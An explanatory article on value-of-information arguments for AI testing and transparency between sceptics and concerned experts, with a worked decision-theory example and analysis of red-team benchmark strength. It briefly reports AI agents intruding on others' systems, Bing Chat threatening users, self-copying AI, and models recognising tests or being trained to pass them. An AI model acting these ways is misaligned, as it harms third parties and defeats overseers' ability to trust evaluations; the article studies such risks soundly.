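# Value-of-information arguments for AI transparency and testing when experts disagree

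## The argument and the people who make it

Value-of-information arguments for AI transparency and testing hold that people who disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence is should still agree to pay to find out. In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before choosing. Proponents argue that if governments restrict AI too much or too little, the mistake could cost far more than a programme of tests, reports and inspections. Since 2024, researchers on both sides of the dispute have made this argument, separately and in one case together.

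Concerned experts are those who think an AI catastrophe is likely enough that they want restrictions now, while sceptics think the chance is very low. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and specialists from both groups. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

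People in this debate want different laws. In 2026, after AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' computer systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the Trump administration refused (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). President Trump's stated reason was that the United States must stay ahead of China, so some of the disagreement is about competition rather than risk. By November, California had unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent lab monitors. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) describes growing fear at that time of recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can train a more powerful successor on its own.

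Compromising between the two sides' policies does not help much, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explain in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They are on the sceptical side, though they decline to give probabilities, and they expect AI to change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and with people in control. If they are right, nonproliferation (licences, export controls and other limits on who may hold powerful AI) concentrates the market and creates single points of failure. If a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, is coming, nonproliferation might help to contain it, while the open release of models, which suits a world of normal AI, could let it escape control. A mixture of the two policies suits neither world, so knowing which world this is would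 be worth a good deal.

### The instruments

Most proposals draw on the same few policy tools. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Disclosure is information that a developer gives to the public, a regulator or outside researchers, by law or by choice. In an audit, someone independent of the developer examines its systems and safety practices and reports on them. Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority promptly about serious failures and harms. Whistleblower protection bars a company from punishing employees who report dangers or rule violations.

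An information regime is the set of rules and bodies that determine what developers test and disclose, who does the testing and who sees the results. A rule within it is an evidence-seeking policy if its purpose is to produce knowledge about a risk rather than to limit what a company may build or sell. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, list fifteen aims for such policies. Some, such as incident reports and outside risk assessments, would be familiar in other industries. Others are more specific to AI. Developers would register their most advanced systems with the government even if they never released them, document how much computing power they use and where, and state whether they have a procedure for shutting a system down.

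### Five premises and two conclusions

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Which AI policy is right depends on facts that sceptics and concerned experts dispute.
2. Evidence that someone could actually obtain bears on those facts.
3. The evidence can arrive in time, and decision-makers would act on it.
4. The evidence would be honest and would address the right questions.
5. Producing it costs less than each side, by its own lights, expects to gain from it.

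Therefore both sides should support producing it.

Neither side has to adopt the other's probabilities. Each side expects the gain in premise 5 by its own estimates, so a sceptic can vote for the tests and remain a sceptic. But that gain depends on the first four premises. If no result could change anyone's choice of policy, because the disagreement is about values or because the evidence is irrelevant, late, ignored or rigged, then learning the result has no value and the tests are not worth running.

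Premise 2 is not obvious, because investigation cannot resolve some kinds of uncertainty. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not; the 2% reflected only the imprecision of the measurements, and further measurements settled the matter. An analyst's 10% for a nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects events that have yet to happen, so more observation is unlikely to remove that uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by pursuing aims its makers did not intend, in the same category as the asteroid. The risk may be zero, and research can help to show whether it is. They intend this classification to play down the risk, which they call "speculative", but premise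 2 requires the uncertainty to be of this kind. The classification may not be wholly correct, because whether the AI systems of the 2030s turn out to be dangerous depends partly on how people design and use them, and no measurement today can reveal decisions that nobody has made.

Premise 4 fails most simply when whoever holds the evidence has a reason to keep it private. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, the Microsoft assistant that sometimes threatened its users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft patched the product but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind the behaviour. Other developers could have learned from such a report, but it was not in Microsoft's interest to write one.

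The conclusion has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, both sides benefit from the evidence, so both should support producing it. On the strong reading, the evidence will resolve their disagreement. The two are easy to confuse, but the premises do not justify moving from the weak reading to the strong one. A concerned expert may back a test expecting an alarming result that would justify restrictions, while a sceptic may back the same test expecting a clean result that would reduce the pressure for them. At most one of them will get the result they expected, and the other can still say that the test was too easy, measured the wrong ability, or used an outdated model. The weak conclusion does not follow from the strong one either, because a test could settle the question a year after an irreversible decision, too late to benefit either side.

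### Evidence for choosing a policy

Steve Newman, now of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, made one of the early versions of the argument in 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Prominent scientists disagreed about the bill. Yann LeCun attacked it, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a letter supporting it. Newman thought vested interests explained only part of the disagreement, because two people he knew and trusted were also divided. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, opposed the bill because AI dangerous enough to justify it had not arrived yet, though it might arrive next month or in ten years. Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast on AI, would have signed the bill because so much was at stake in preventing catastrophic misuse. Newman thought each of them had chosen a policy to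 suit the future he imagined.

Newman proposed arguing less about what might happen and measuring more. He wanted funding for research on measuring and forecasting what models can do, access for researchers to models still in development, and a requirement that companies report their internal evaluations. He also wanted society to watch for early signs of trouble. Hospitals could screen patients with unusual illnesses in case an artificial virus was beginning to spread, and cloud providers could look for AI systems copying themselves. The duties would fall on the largest projects, and companies could report trade secrets in general terms or to a small group. He said explicitly that none of this was a reason to delay other action, since uncertainty about AI would never go away entirely.

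His version relies on premises 1 and 2, and one of his examples shows how hard it can be to satisfy premise 2. Long after OpenAI released GPT-4, someone discovered that it could play chess if the user worded the request in just the right way, so a test may find nothing because the test is poor.

Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047, insisting that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. Casper and colleagues reply that whether a shortage of evidence is a good reason to reject a law depends on the kind of law. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They argue that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate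 though not necessarily decisive argument for postponing substantive rules, but that it is an argument for adopting process rules that produce evidence, since those rules are meant to improve that understanding.

The argument depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a law applies to any system whose development exceeds a certain cost or amount of computing power, both of which are crude proxies for danger. If the law restricts how companies may deploy systems above the threshold, a badly placed threshold can keep harmless products off the market, so legislators need to weigh the benefits and drawbacks carefully before setting it. If the law only requires companies to register those systems, the worst outcome of a badly placed threshold is that some companies fill in forms that regulators never meant for them. Casper and colleagues consider that risk negligible compared with the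 risks in question.

Casper and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that fifteen sets of duties would overburden developers. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly committed to even the most demanding of them, but this reply is weaker for smaller firms that have made no such commitment. The second objection is that the information would lead to restrictions and lawsuits. They accept that it might, but only by persuading policymakers, and they think it would be precarious to argue that a democratic society needs protection from knowing what it is consuming. A sceptic could accept all of that and still worry, because false alarms can also persuade people.

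Lawyers commonly advise companies against writing down the dangers of their products, because the documents can turn up in court. Casper and colleagues want to reverse this incentive. They argue that companies would take more care if developers had to document their risks and courts could compare one developer's documents with another's. They may well be right, but then the rule would change how companies behave as well as provide information. A concerned expert will count that change as a benefit and a sceptic may count it as a drawback, but neither is part of the value of information in the strict sense.

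One target of Casper and colleagues' paper was a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who held that "highly committal" AI policy should meet a high evidentiary standard. Casper and colleagues called the article's proposed milestones unworkably vague and objected that five of the seventeen had not disclosed their industry ties. In July 2025 the same seventeen people and three more published a fuller and much more specific statement in *Science*, in which they listed company roles and acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries had exploited uncertainty to hold off regulation. They recommend that policymakers encourage developers to test models before release and to work with trusted outsiders in doing so, require major companies to disclose more about their safety practices to the public and governments, monitor harms after deployment, and protect good-faith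 researchers from legal action. Throughout, they want attention to marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what existing tools such as search engines make possible.

Their most useful addition concerns the second half of premise 3, that somebody would act on the evidence. They point to if-then protocols, which set out in advance how to respond to particular evidence. Policymakers already use these in fields such as fiscal and climate policy. People who disagree about when the evidence will appear can still work together on the response. A sceptic who agrees to a strict rule that takes effect only after an alarming test result expects to give up little, because they do not expect that result.

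### Evidence as preparation

A value-of-information calculation multiplies probabilities by stakes, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject that arithmetic for AI risk. An insurer can price a car policy from past accidents, and a poker player can work from an exact model of the game. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI catastrophe has neither a useful class of similar past events nor a precise model, so people's estimates vary by orders of magnitude. They also think it is uncertain whether each policy would help or harm. If they are right, nobody can do the calculation that premise 5 requires.

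Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by another route. They argue that policymakers should prefer measures that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false. Transparency requirements meet this standard, as do reporting of adverse events, whistleblower protection, legal protection for researchers and more technical expertise in government. They call these "no regret" policies and say of transparency that "no compromise is needed" between the camps, though they allow that policymakers must balance the interests of industry against those of outsiders. Their larger aim is resilience, which means acting now to cope better with unforeseen developments. Evidence is therefore useful less for choosing the best policy today than for helping governments act well later. A policy's effect on evidence also matters when the policy has some other purpose.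 For example, models that anyone can download make independent research on risks easier, while models kept on a company's servers make it easier to monitor how people use them.

This version of the argument is attractive because it doesn't require people to agree on probabilities. However, it works only if the measures are cheap in every plausible future, so their cost is still an issue.

The view of AI as normal technology also comes with a different idea of what to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) is that a long causal chain connects increases in AI capability to effects on society, and that the benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Someone who believes this will want to know how people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers know strikingly little about what criminals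 and other hostile users do with it, and that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, draws on news reports and so inherits their biases. Someone who fears recursive self-improvement will care far more about what happens inside laboratories before anything is released. Both can sincerely support gathering more evidence but disagree about which evidence to gather.

### Evidence for ending the dispute

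Beyond choosing policies well, Narayanan and his nineteen co-authors in *Science* recommend that policymakers help to form a scientific consensus, perhaps through an international panel like the one on climate change. They concede that divisions over matters such as the rate of progress will make this difficult. A few months earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that empirical evidence would probably not resolve the differences in worldview between the camps and that a consensus of experts was unlikely. The two positions are just about compatible if the hope is for experts to agree on particular findings rather than on the whole outlook.

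In November 2025, three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon transforms the world, joined Narayanan and Kapoor in setting out what the two camps agree on. Three of the eleven points in their statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, bear directly on the argument. In point 8 they call for mandatory transparency about safety measures, independent audits during training and at the end of it, stronger whistleblower protection, and safe harbours that let outside researchers probe AI systems without legal risk. In point 9 they call on governments to build the expertise to follow what the industry is doing. Point 11 concerns a secret intelligence explosion, a burst of rapid improvement inside a company as AI systems improve AI systems. The two camps disagree about whether an intelligence explosion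 is likely, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside bottlenecks to prevent it, but they all think a secret one would be dangerous. They want information about capabilities, safety incidents and test results to reach the public quickly.

So far this is the weak conclusion, in which each team supports the same measures for its own reasons. The end of the statement comes closer to the strong conclusion. There the authors say that it matters to learn early which of the two futures is coming, and that they are working together on metrics to distinguish between those futures.

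The statement also gives a reason to doubt that new evidence will soon settle the disagreement. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where several participants tried and failed to find near-term questions on which they firmly disagreed. Their predictions for the next few years largely overlapped. Evidence can distinguish two views only where they predict different things, so if both teams expect much the same events until about 2028, watching those events will teach them little about who is right. The teams also agreed that evaluations often fail to detect misalignment in AI systems, which is a problem for any argument that relies on premise 4.

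Narayanan and Kapoor have since been collecting evidence with different collaborators. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues launched CRUX in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. It is a group of 17 researchers with "a range of expectations about the future of AI" who run long, realistic tests of AI agents. (A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger dispute.) Newman and Bommasani are members, but none of the *AI 2027* authors is listed.

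Its second study addressed the most important question dividing the camps, whether AI can do AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who had written those papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The more serious limitation for settling the dispute is that the result fits both views. At the time of the joint statement, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything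 the best humans can, so a failure in mid-2026 is consistent with their forecasts. A success would have counted more against the other side, since Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged, in a passage that the Asterisk statement quotes, that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement comes about.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. This non-profit research organisation will repeat such tests with newer models and study how fast AI spreads through the economy. That same month, according to Hashim and colleagues, a report that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's AI development raised fears of catastrophe to a new high among people who were already worried.

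Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust some of the shifts in opinion toward their own view. Interest in their essay surged after the release of GPT-5 in 2025 disappointed many users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they called this surge strange and asked how reliable people's evidence had been if one product update could change their minds about the whole course of AI.

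## How much a test is worth to people with different beliefs

Premise 5 of the argument compares the cost of evidence with what each side expects to gain from it, so each side needs a way to quantify that gain. Decision theorists developed one in the 1960s. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), applied it to sampling, where someone must decide how much data to collect before acting. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard complained that Claude Shannon's theory of information dealt only with probabilities, and argued that nobody can say how much an uncertainty matters without also considering what is at stake.

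### A running example

Suppose a government must decide whether to restrict a new AI system. Restricting it causes 10 units of harm, whether or not the system is dangerous. Leaving it unrestricted causes no harm if the system is safe and 100 units if it is dangerous. These numbers are invented, and we assume that a restriction completely prevents the harm a dangerous system would otherwise cause.

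If the probability of danger is *p*, leaving the system alone has an expected loss of 100*p*. That is more than 10 when *p* is above 10%, so the government should restrict the system in that case and leave it alone when *p* is below 10%.

The sceptic, whose prior is 1%, would leave the system alone and expect a loss of 1. The concerned expert, whose prior is 20%, would restrict it and accept a loss of 10, because leaving it alone has an expected loss of 20. They agree on the size of the possible losses and differ only on the probability.

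Suppose a clairvoyant could give them perfect information by telling them for certain whether the system is dangerous. Each would then restrict it only if it was dangerous. The sceptic puts the chance of that at 1%, so their expected loss would fall from 1 to 0.1, a gain of 0.9. The concerned expert's expected loss would fall from 10 to 2, a gain of 8. Each expert's gain is the most that any test of this system could be worth to them.

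Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones. The sceptic expects a positive result 5.75% of the time: 0.8% from dangerous systems and 4.95% from safe ones. Restricting the system after every positive result adds 0.575 to the expected loss. The sceptic also expects the test to miss a dangerous system 0.2% of the time, which adds another 0.2. The total is 0.775, compared with 1 without the test, so the test is worth 0.225 to the sceptic.

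The concerned expert expects the test to come back positive 20% of the time, which adds 2 to their expected loss, and to miss a danger 4% of the time, which adds 4. Their total expected loss is 6 with the test and 10 without it, so the test is worth 4 to them.

| | Sceptic | Concerned expert |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of danger | 1% | 20% |
| Choice without a test | leave alone | restrict |
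| Expected loss without a test | 1 | 10 |
| Expected loss with the test | 0.775 | 6 |
| Value of the test | 0.225 | 4 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.9 | 8 |
| Posterior after a positive result | 13.9% | 80% |
| Posterior after a negative result | 0.2% | 5% |

The general formula does the same sum for any number of actions and results:

value of information = minₐ E[L(a)] − Σₑ P(e) · minₐ E[L(a) | e]

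Here *a* is an action, L(*a*) is the loss it leads to, and *e* is a possible test result. The first term is the smallest expected loss for someone who must choose now. The second is the smallest expected loss after seeing a result, averaged over the possible results and weighted by their probabilities.

The concerned expert would restrict the system anyway, so they gain only from a negative result, which lets them lift the restriction from a system that is probably safe. The sceptic would let the system through, so they gain only from a positive result, which lets them stop it. The test is therefore valuable to each of them only because they might find out that they were wrong. Someone who backs a test because they expect it to prove them right is trying to influence somebody else's decision.

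### Agreeing on what to do

Bayes' rule multiplies a person's odds that the system is dangerous by the result's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is dangerous divided by its probability if the system is safe. For a positive result this is 80% divided by 5%, or 16. For a negative result it is 20% divided by 95%, or about 0.21. A positive result raises the sceptic's odds from 1:99 to 16:99, a probability of 13.9%, and the concerned expert's odds from 1:4 to 16:4, a probability of 80%.

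Both figures are above 10%, so after a positive result both people want to restrict the system. After a negative result the sceptic's estimate is 0.2% and the concerned expert's is 5%, so both want to leave it alone. They wanted opposite policies before the test, but they will agree on what to do whichever result it gives. Their estimates of the danger still differ, by a factor of nearly six after a positive result and more than twenty after a negative one, but that difference no longer affects what the government should do.

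They can also foresee this, so before anyone runs the test, both can sign an if-then rule under which the government restricts the system if the test flags it and leaves it alone otherwise. AI companies' frontier safety policies have a similar structure, tying protective measures to what tests find their models can do. The speaker in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls this an elegant way to use tests of dangerous capabilities.

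The test is worth even more to each side when the other side is in charge. If the sceptic runs the government, the system goes unrestricted without a test, and the concerned expert expects a loss of 20. With the test they expect a loss of 6, so persuading the sceptic to run it is worth 14 to them. If the concerned expert runs the government, the sceptic expects to lose 10 to a restriction they think is probably pointless. The test cuts this loss to 0.775, so it is worth more than 9 to the sceptic. These figures measure the value of changing someone else's choice, not the value of information in the strict sense, but this kind of value probably explains much of the real support for testing.

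### Good's theorem

The test helped in both calculations. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can never make a rational decision-maker expect to do worse. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose a horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that and everything else a bettor knows. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second probability if each is correct for its own evidence. Good answered that acting on more evidence has at least as high an expected pay-off.

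Others reached similar results before Good. Leonard Savage proved a version in 1954, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey sketched another in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in an archive in 1986.

The proof is short.

1. Call the action that looks best before the test *a\**. Anyone who runs the test can still choose *a\** afterwards.
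2. After each possible result, the decision-maker picks whichever action then has the smallest expected loss. By their own updated probabilities, this is at least as good as *a\**.
3. Averaged over all the results, the expected loss from always choosing *a\** is exactly what it was before the test, because the probabilities of the results add up to 1 and the posteriors average out to the prior.
4. So the average loss of someone who chooses after seeing the result is no higher than the loss from *a\**. It is strictly lower if there is some chance of a result after which another action is better.

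In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare acting on test results to setting taxes state by state. Suppose the US government wants to maximise total income and must choose one tax schedule for the whole country. If it could instead choose the best schedule for each state separately, the total could not be lower, because every state would do at least as well as under the single schedule. Each possible test result corresponds to a state, and a decision-maker who sees the result can choose a different action for each one.

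Good's theorem has several conditions, and real tests of AI can fail to meet most of them. One is that the evidence must be free, which for Ahmed and Salow means that getting it takes no money or time and gives up no other opportunities. If the test in the running example costs 1, its net value to the concerned expert falls to 3 and the sceptic should refuse it. A test also isn't free if it delays a decision until it is too late to act.

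The decision-maker must also expect to update correctly and then choose well. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* gives two cases where this condition fails. In one, a captor is about to insert a worm into a prisoner's brain that will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. In the other, a compulsive loser understands the evidence perfectly and then picks the worst action available. Premise 3, that decision-makers would act on the evidence, is the same condition applied to governments.

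Good calculates the average gain using the decision-maker's own probabilities before the test, so the test may not actually leave anyone better off. The test in the example wrongly clears one in five dangerous systems, and a concerned expert who trusts such a result will lose 100 where they would otherwise have lost 10. They should still run the test, because they think this outcome is unlikely enough that they expect to gain on average.

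The inquiry must not change the facts or the available actions. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. The inquiry also must not change how anyone else behaves. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that other people's responses to information can leave everyone worse off. For AI, the most obvious worry is that a developer who knows a test is coming will train its system to pass.

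Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds an everyday exception. Someone who wants to read a crime novel for the suspense should refuse a free plot summary, because learning who did it makes one of their options, reading the book, less valuable.

Ahmed and Salow describe a more puzzling case, in which an unmarked clock has a hand that points to one of 60 positions. An observer can tell where it points only to within one position on either side. They can pay 60 cents to bet on whether the position is odd or even, and they get $1 if they are right. If the hand is at 53, the observer can narrow it down to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so they bet on even and lose. If the hand is at an even position, they bet on odd and lose. Since they lose wherever the hand points, they would do better not to look.

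The example works because the observer does not know exactly what evidence they have. If they knew that they had narrowed the hand's position down to 52, 53 or 54, they could work out that it was at 53. Philosophers dispute whether perception ever works like this. If it does, Good's theorem requires evidence whose content is clear to the person receiving it, and a vague report from an evaluator may not be clear enough.

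### People without a single probability

Good's proof also requires a definite prior, and London and Mohseni note that the guarantee can fail for people whose probabilities are imprecise. Narayanan and Kapoor, who decline to give probabilities for AI catastrophe, could therefore say that Good's theorem does not apply to them.

The running example suggests a partial answer. An official might say only that the chance of danger is between 1% and 20%. Before the test they cannot decide, because 1% favours leaving the system alone and 20% favours restricting it. Their range becomes 13.9% to 80% after a positive result, entirely above the 10% threshold for restriction, and 0.2% to 5% after a negative result, entirely below it. Either result therefore settles the decision, and the test has positive value at every probability in the original range. The official is in the same position as a committee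 made up of the sceptic, the concerned expert and everyone in between.

This works because both ends of the range are moderate enough for the test to move them across the 10% line. An official who would say only that the risk was between 0% and 100% would still be unable to decide after the test.

### The limits of the range

For anyone whose prior *p* is below 10%, catching a dangerous system saves 90 (the 100 avoided minus the 10 spent on the restriction), and flagging a safe one loses the 10 spent on restricting it. The value of the test is therefore 0.8 × 90 × *p* − 0.05 × 10 × (1 − *p*), or 72.5*p* − 0.5. This is zero when *p* is 1/145, or about 0.7%.

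When *p* is above 10%, the person would restrict the system if there were no test. The test helps by clearing safe systems and hurts by clearing dangerous ones, so its value is 0.95 × 10 × (1 − *p*) − 0.2 × 90 × *p*, or 9.5 − 27.5*p*. This is zero when *p* is about 34.5%.

So the test has value only for people with priors between about 0.7% and 34.5%. It is worth most, 6.75, to someone whose prior is 10%, because that person has no reason to prefer one policy over another. Böttcher and Felder (2025) give the same formula for medical tests in general in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*. They note that the philosopher Charles Peirce used the first half of it in 1884 to value tornado forecasts.

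Likelihood ratios are a faster way to find the limits, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes this method for doctors. The 10% line corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. A positive result multiplies a person's odds by 16, so those odds reach the line only if they start at 1 to 144 or higher, which gives the lower limit of 0.7%. A negative result multiplies the odds by 0.21, so dividing the odds at the line by 0.21 gives the upper limit.

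Doctors have used such limits for decades. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked them out in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below a "testing" threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above a "test-treatment" threshold, they should treat without testing.

*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to malaria in rural Burkina Faso, where official guidance was to test every patient with a fever. In the rainy season, malaria caused about 63% of fevers in children under five. Untreated malaria kills many children and the treatment is very safe, so the test was useful only if the probability of malaria was below 3.2%. A nurse should therefore treat these children without testing them.

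For older patients in the rainy season the probability was 25.1%. This fell between the thresholds of 3% and 60.9%, so testing was worthwhile if costs were ignored. When Bisoffi and colleagues included the costs of the test and the drugs, testing was no longer worthwhile, because the test was worth at most €0.64 and cost €0.71.

### The most confident people

Suppose someone in the running example starts with a 0.12% probability that the system is dangerous. The sceptical group in Rosenberg and colleagues' study gave this figure for an existential catastrophe, which is a different question from whether one particular system is dangerous. A positive result raises it to only 1.9%, so they would leave the system alone whatever the test showed, and the test is worth nothing to them. The concerned group's 20% is well inside the range where the test has value. Someone at 50% is outside it, because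 a negative result leaves them at 17% and they would still restrict the system.

Both people would change their beliefs by exactly as much as the evidence justifies, so neither is irrational or closed-minded. The test is too weak to change what they would do.

A binding rule makes things worse for the people who are most certain. Under Good's theorem, free evidence never has negative value because a person can always ignore it, but a binding rule forces the government to follow the test. The sceptic at 0.12% expects the rule to increase losses by about 0.4, nearly all of it from restrictions on safe systems. The person at 50% expects it to increase losses by 4.25, mostly from dangerous systems that pass the test. An if-then rule that suits moderates on both sides can therefore lose the support of the most certain people, who have good reason to object.

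Testing is worth much more to sceptics when they are not in charge. A sceptic at 0.12% who lives under a government run by concerned experts expects to lose 10 to a restriction. A rule that makes the restriction depend on the test cuts that loss to about 0.5. So the most confident sceptics should oppose the rule if they expect to get their way without it, and strongly support it if they expect to be overruled. Their support for testing may depend more on who holds power than on their beliefs about AI.

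### Larger stakes

People who want more testing often appeal to the size of the possible harm, but a larger possible harm makes a test useful to some people and no longer useful to others. Suppose a dangerous system would cause a loss of 1,000, while a restriction would still cause a loss of 10. The government should now restrict the system at any probability of danger above 1%, and the test now has value at probabilities between 0.06% and 4.6%. The sceptic at 0.12% now has a reason to run the test, but the concerned expert at 20% no longer does, because they would restrict the system even after a negative result.

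Bisoffi and colleagues state that, in medicine, a more serious disease or a safer treatment moves both limits in the same direction, while a more accurate test moves them apart. In the running example, the odds at the upper limit are 76 times the odds at the lower limit whatever the stakes, because that ratio depends only on the test's accuracy. An argument about stakes can therefore persuade sceptics to run the test while giving concerned experts a reason to skip it and restrict straight away.

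If both losses grow in proportion, the range of beliefs for which a free test is worth having stays the same. If the test has a price, larger losses widen the range because the price is smaller relative to them. At a price of 1, the test in the original example is worth buying only for people who put the probability of danger between about 2.1% and 30.9%. If the loss is 100 from a restriction and 1,000 from a dangerous system, the range at the same price widens to between about 0.8% and 34.2%, so the sceptic at 1% should buy the test.

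The example also assumes that everyone agrees on the losses. In practice, a concerned expert may think a catastrophe would be far worse than a sceptic does, or a sceptic may think restrictions would cause far greater losses than the concerned expert does. Each person then has their own threshold for restricting the system and their own range, so a result that changes both their beliefs can still leave them wanting different policies.

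### Better tests, and better for whom

Making a test more accurate is the surest way to make it valuable to confident people on both sides. A test that caught 95% of dangerous systems and flagged only 1% of safe ones would have value for people whose prior probability that a system is dangerous is between 0.12% and 69%. The sceptic, at 0.12%, is just inside that range, but the test would be worth only 0.003 to them, so almost any cost would outweigh its value.

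It isn't always clear which of two tests is better. David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) defines one experiment as more informative than another if every set of risks that a decision-maker could achieve with the second is also achievable with the first. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that this is equivalent to being able to imitate the worse experiment by adding random noise to the better one. Suppose an office loses a quarter of the positive results, at random, from the test in the running example. The test then catches 60% of dangerous systems and flags 3.75% of safe ones. Nobody should prefer this version to the original, whatever their prior or their stakes.

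For many pairs of tests, which one is worth more depends on a person's beliefs. For example, a more sensitive test might catch 95% of dangerous systems but flag 30% of safe ones. The concerned expert wants reassurance, and a negative result from this test is very reassuring, so it is worth 4.7 to them, compared with 4 for the original. It is worth nothing to the sceptic, because it gives so many false alarms that a positive result would raise their estimate of the probability of danger from 1% to only about 3%. Someone who starts at 50% would find the sensitive test useful but not the original.

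Two people who support testing can still disagree about which test to run. Sceptics get more from tests with few false alarms, while concerned experts get more from tests that rarely miss a danger. This disagreement can arise without hidden motives, but people with an interest in the result can exploit it when they design the test.

Economists have looked for rankings that settle more cases. Chen (2025), in *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order*, proposes two that are less demanding than Blackwell's and suit choices between two actions. Neither can rank the two tests above, because Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that when there are only two possible states of the world, such as safe and dangerous, considering only these simpler choices gives the same ranking as considering all decisions. The ranking then depends only on the rates of the two kinds of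 error.

### How strong real tests are

The test in the running example is stronger than many real ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much evidence AI safety benchmarks can provide. These benchmarks are fixed sets of prompts that testers give to a model to see how often it produces harmful output. One of Kaur's cases has 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. In this case, a dangerous model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts on average, and an acceptable one once in 2,000.

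If the model produces no harmful output on the 520 prompts, the likelihood ratio is 0.77. That would lower the concerned expert's probability from 20% to about 16%, and they would still restrict the system. No other result from this benchmark would lower it further, so the benchmark can't change their decision and is worth nothing to them. One harmful output has a likelihood ratio of 1.54 and raises the sceptic's probability from 1% to 1.5%. Four harmful outputs would raise it above 10%, but even a dangerous model would produce that many in only about one run in 500.

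The concerned expert would need to see about 1,620 clean prompts before lifting the restriction. If the harm were a hundred times rarer in both kinds of model, they would need about 162,000, more than the 100,000 Kaur uses as an example of a practical limit. Benchmarks are much more informative about common harms. If a dangerous model misbehaves once in 100 prompts and an acceptable one once in 200, 520 clean prompts lower the concerned expert's probability from 20% to below 2%.

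These calculations treat each prompt as an independent trial. A clean result would be worth less if the model recognised the test and behaved well only while it lasted. The calculations also assume that a dangerous model produces harmful outputs only twice as often as an acceptable one. If it produced them a hundred times as often, each harmful output would be much stronger evidence of danger, but a clean run would still show little about very rare harms.

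For rare harms, Kaur proposes a test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose a skilled team of attackers can make a dangerous model misbehave in 90% of its campaigns and an acceptable one in only 10%. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts on the benchmark with the one-in-1,000 harm rate, and would lower the concerned expert's probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to under 3%. But if the team succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, the result is not evidence either way. Evaluators often report only how often attacks succeed, which alone does not show whether a test could change anyone's decision.

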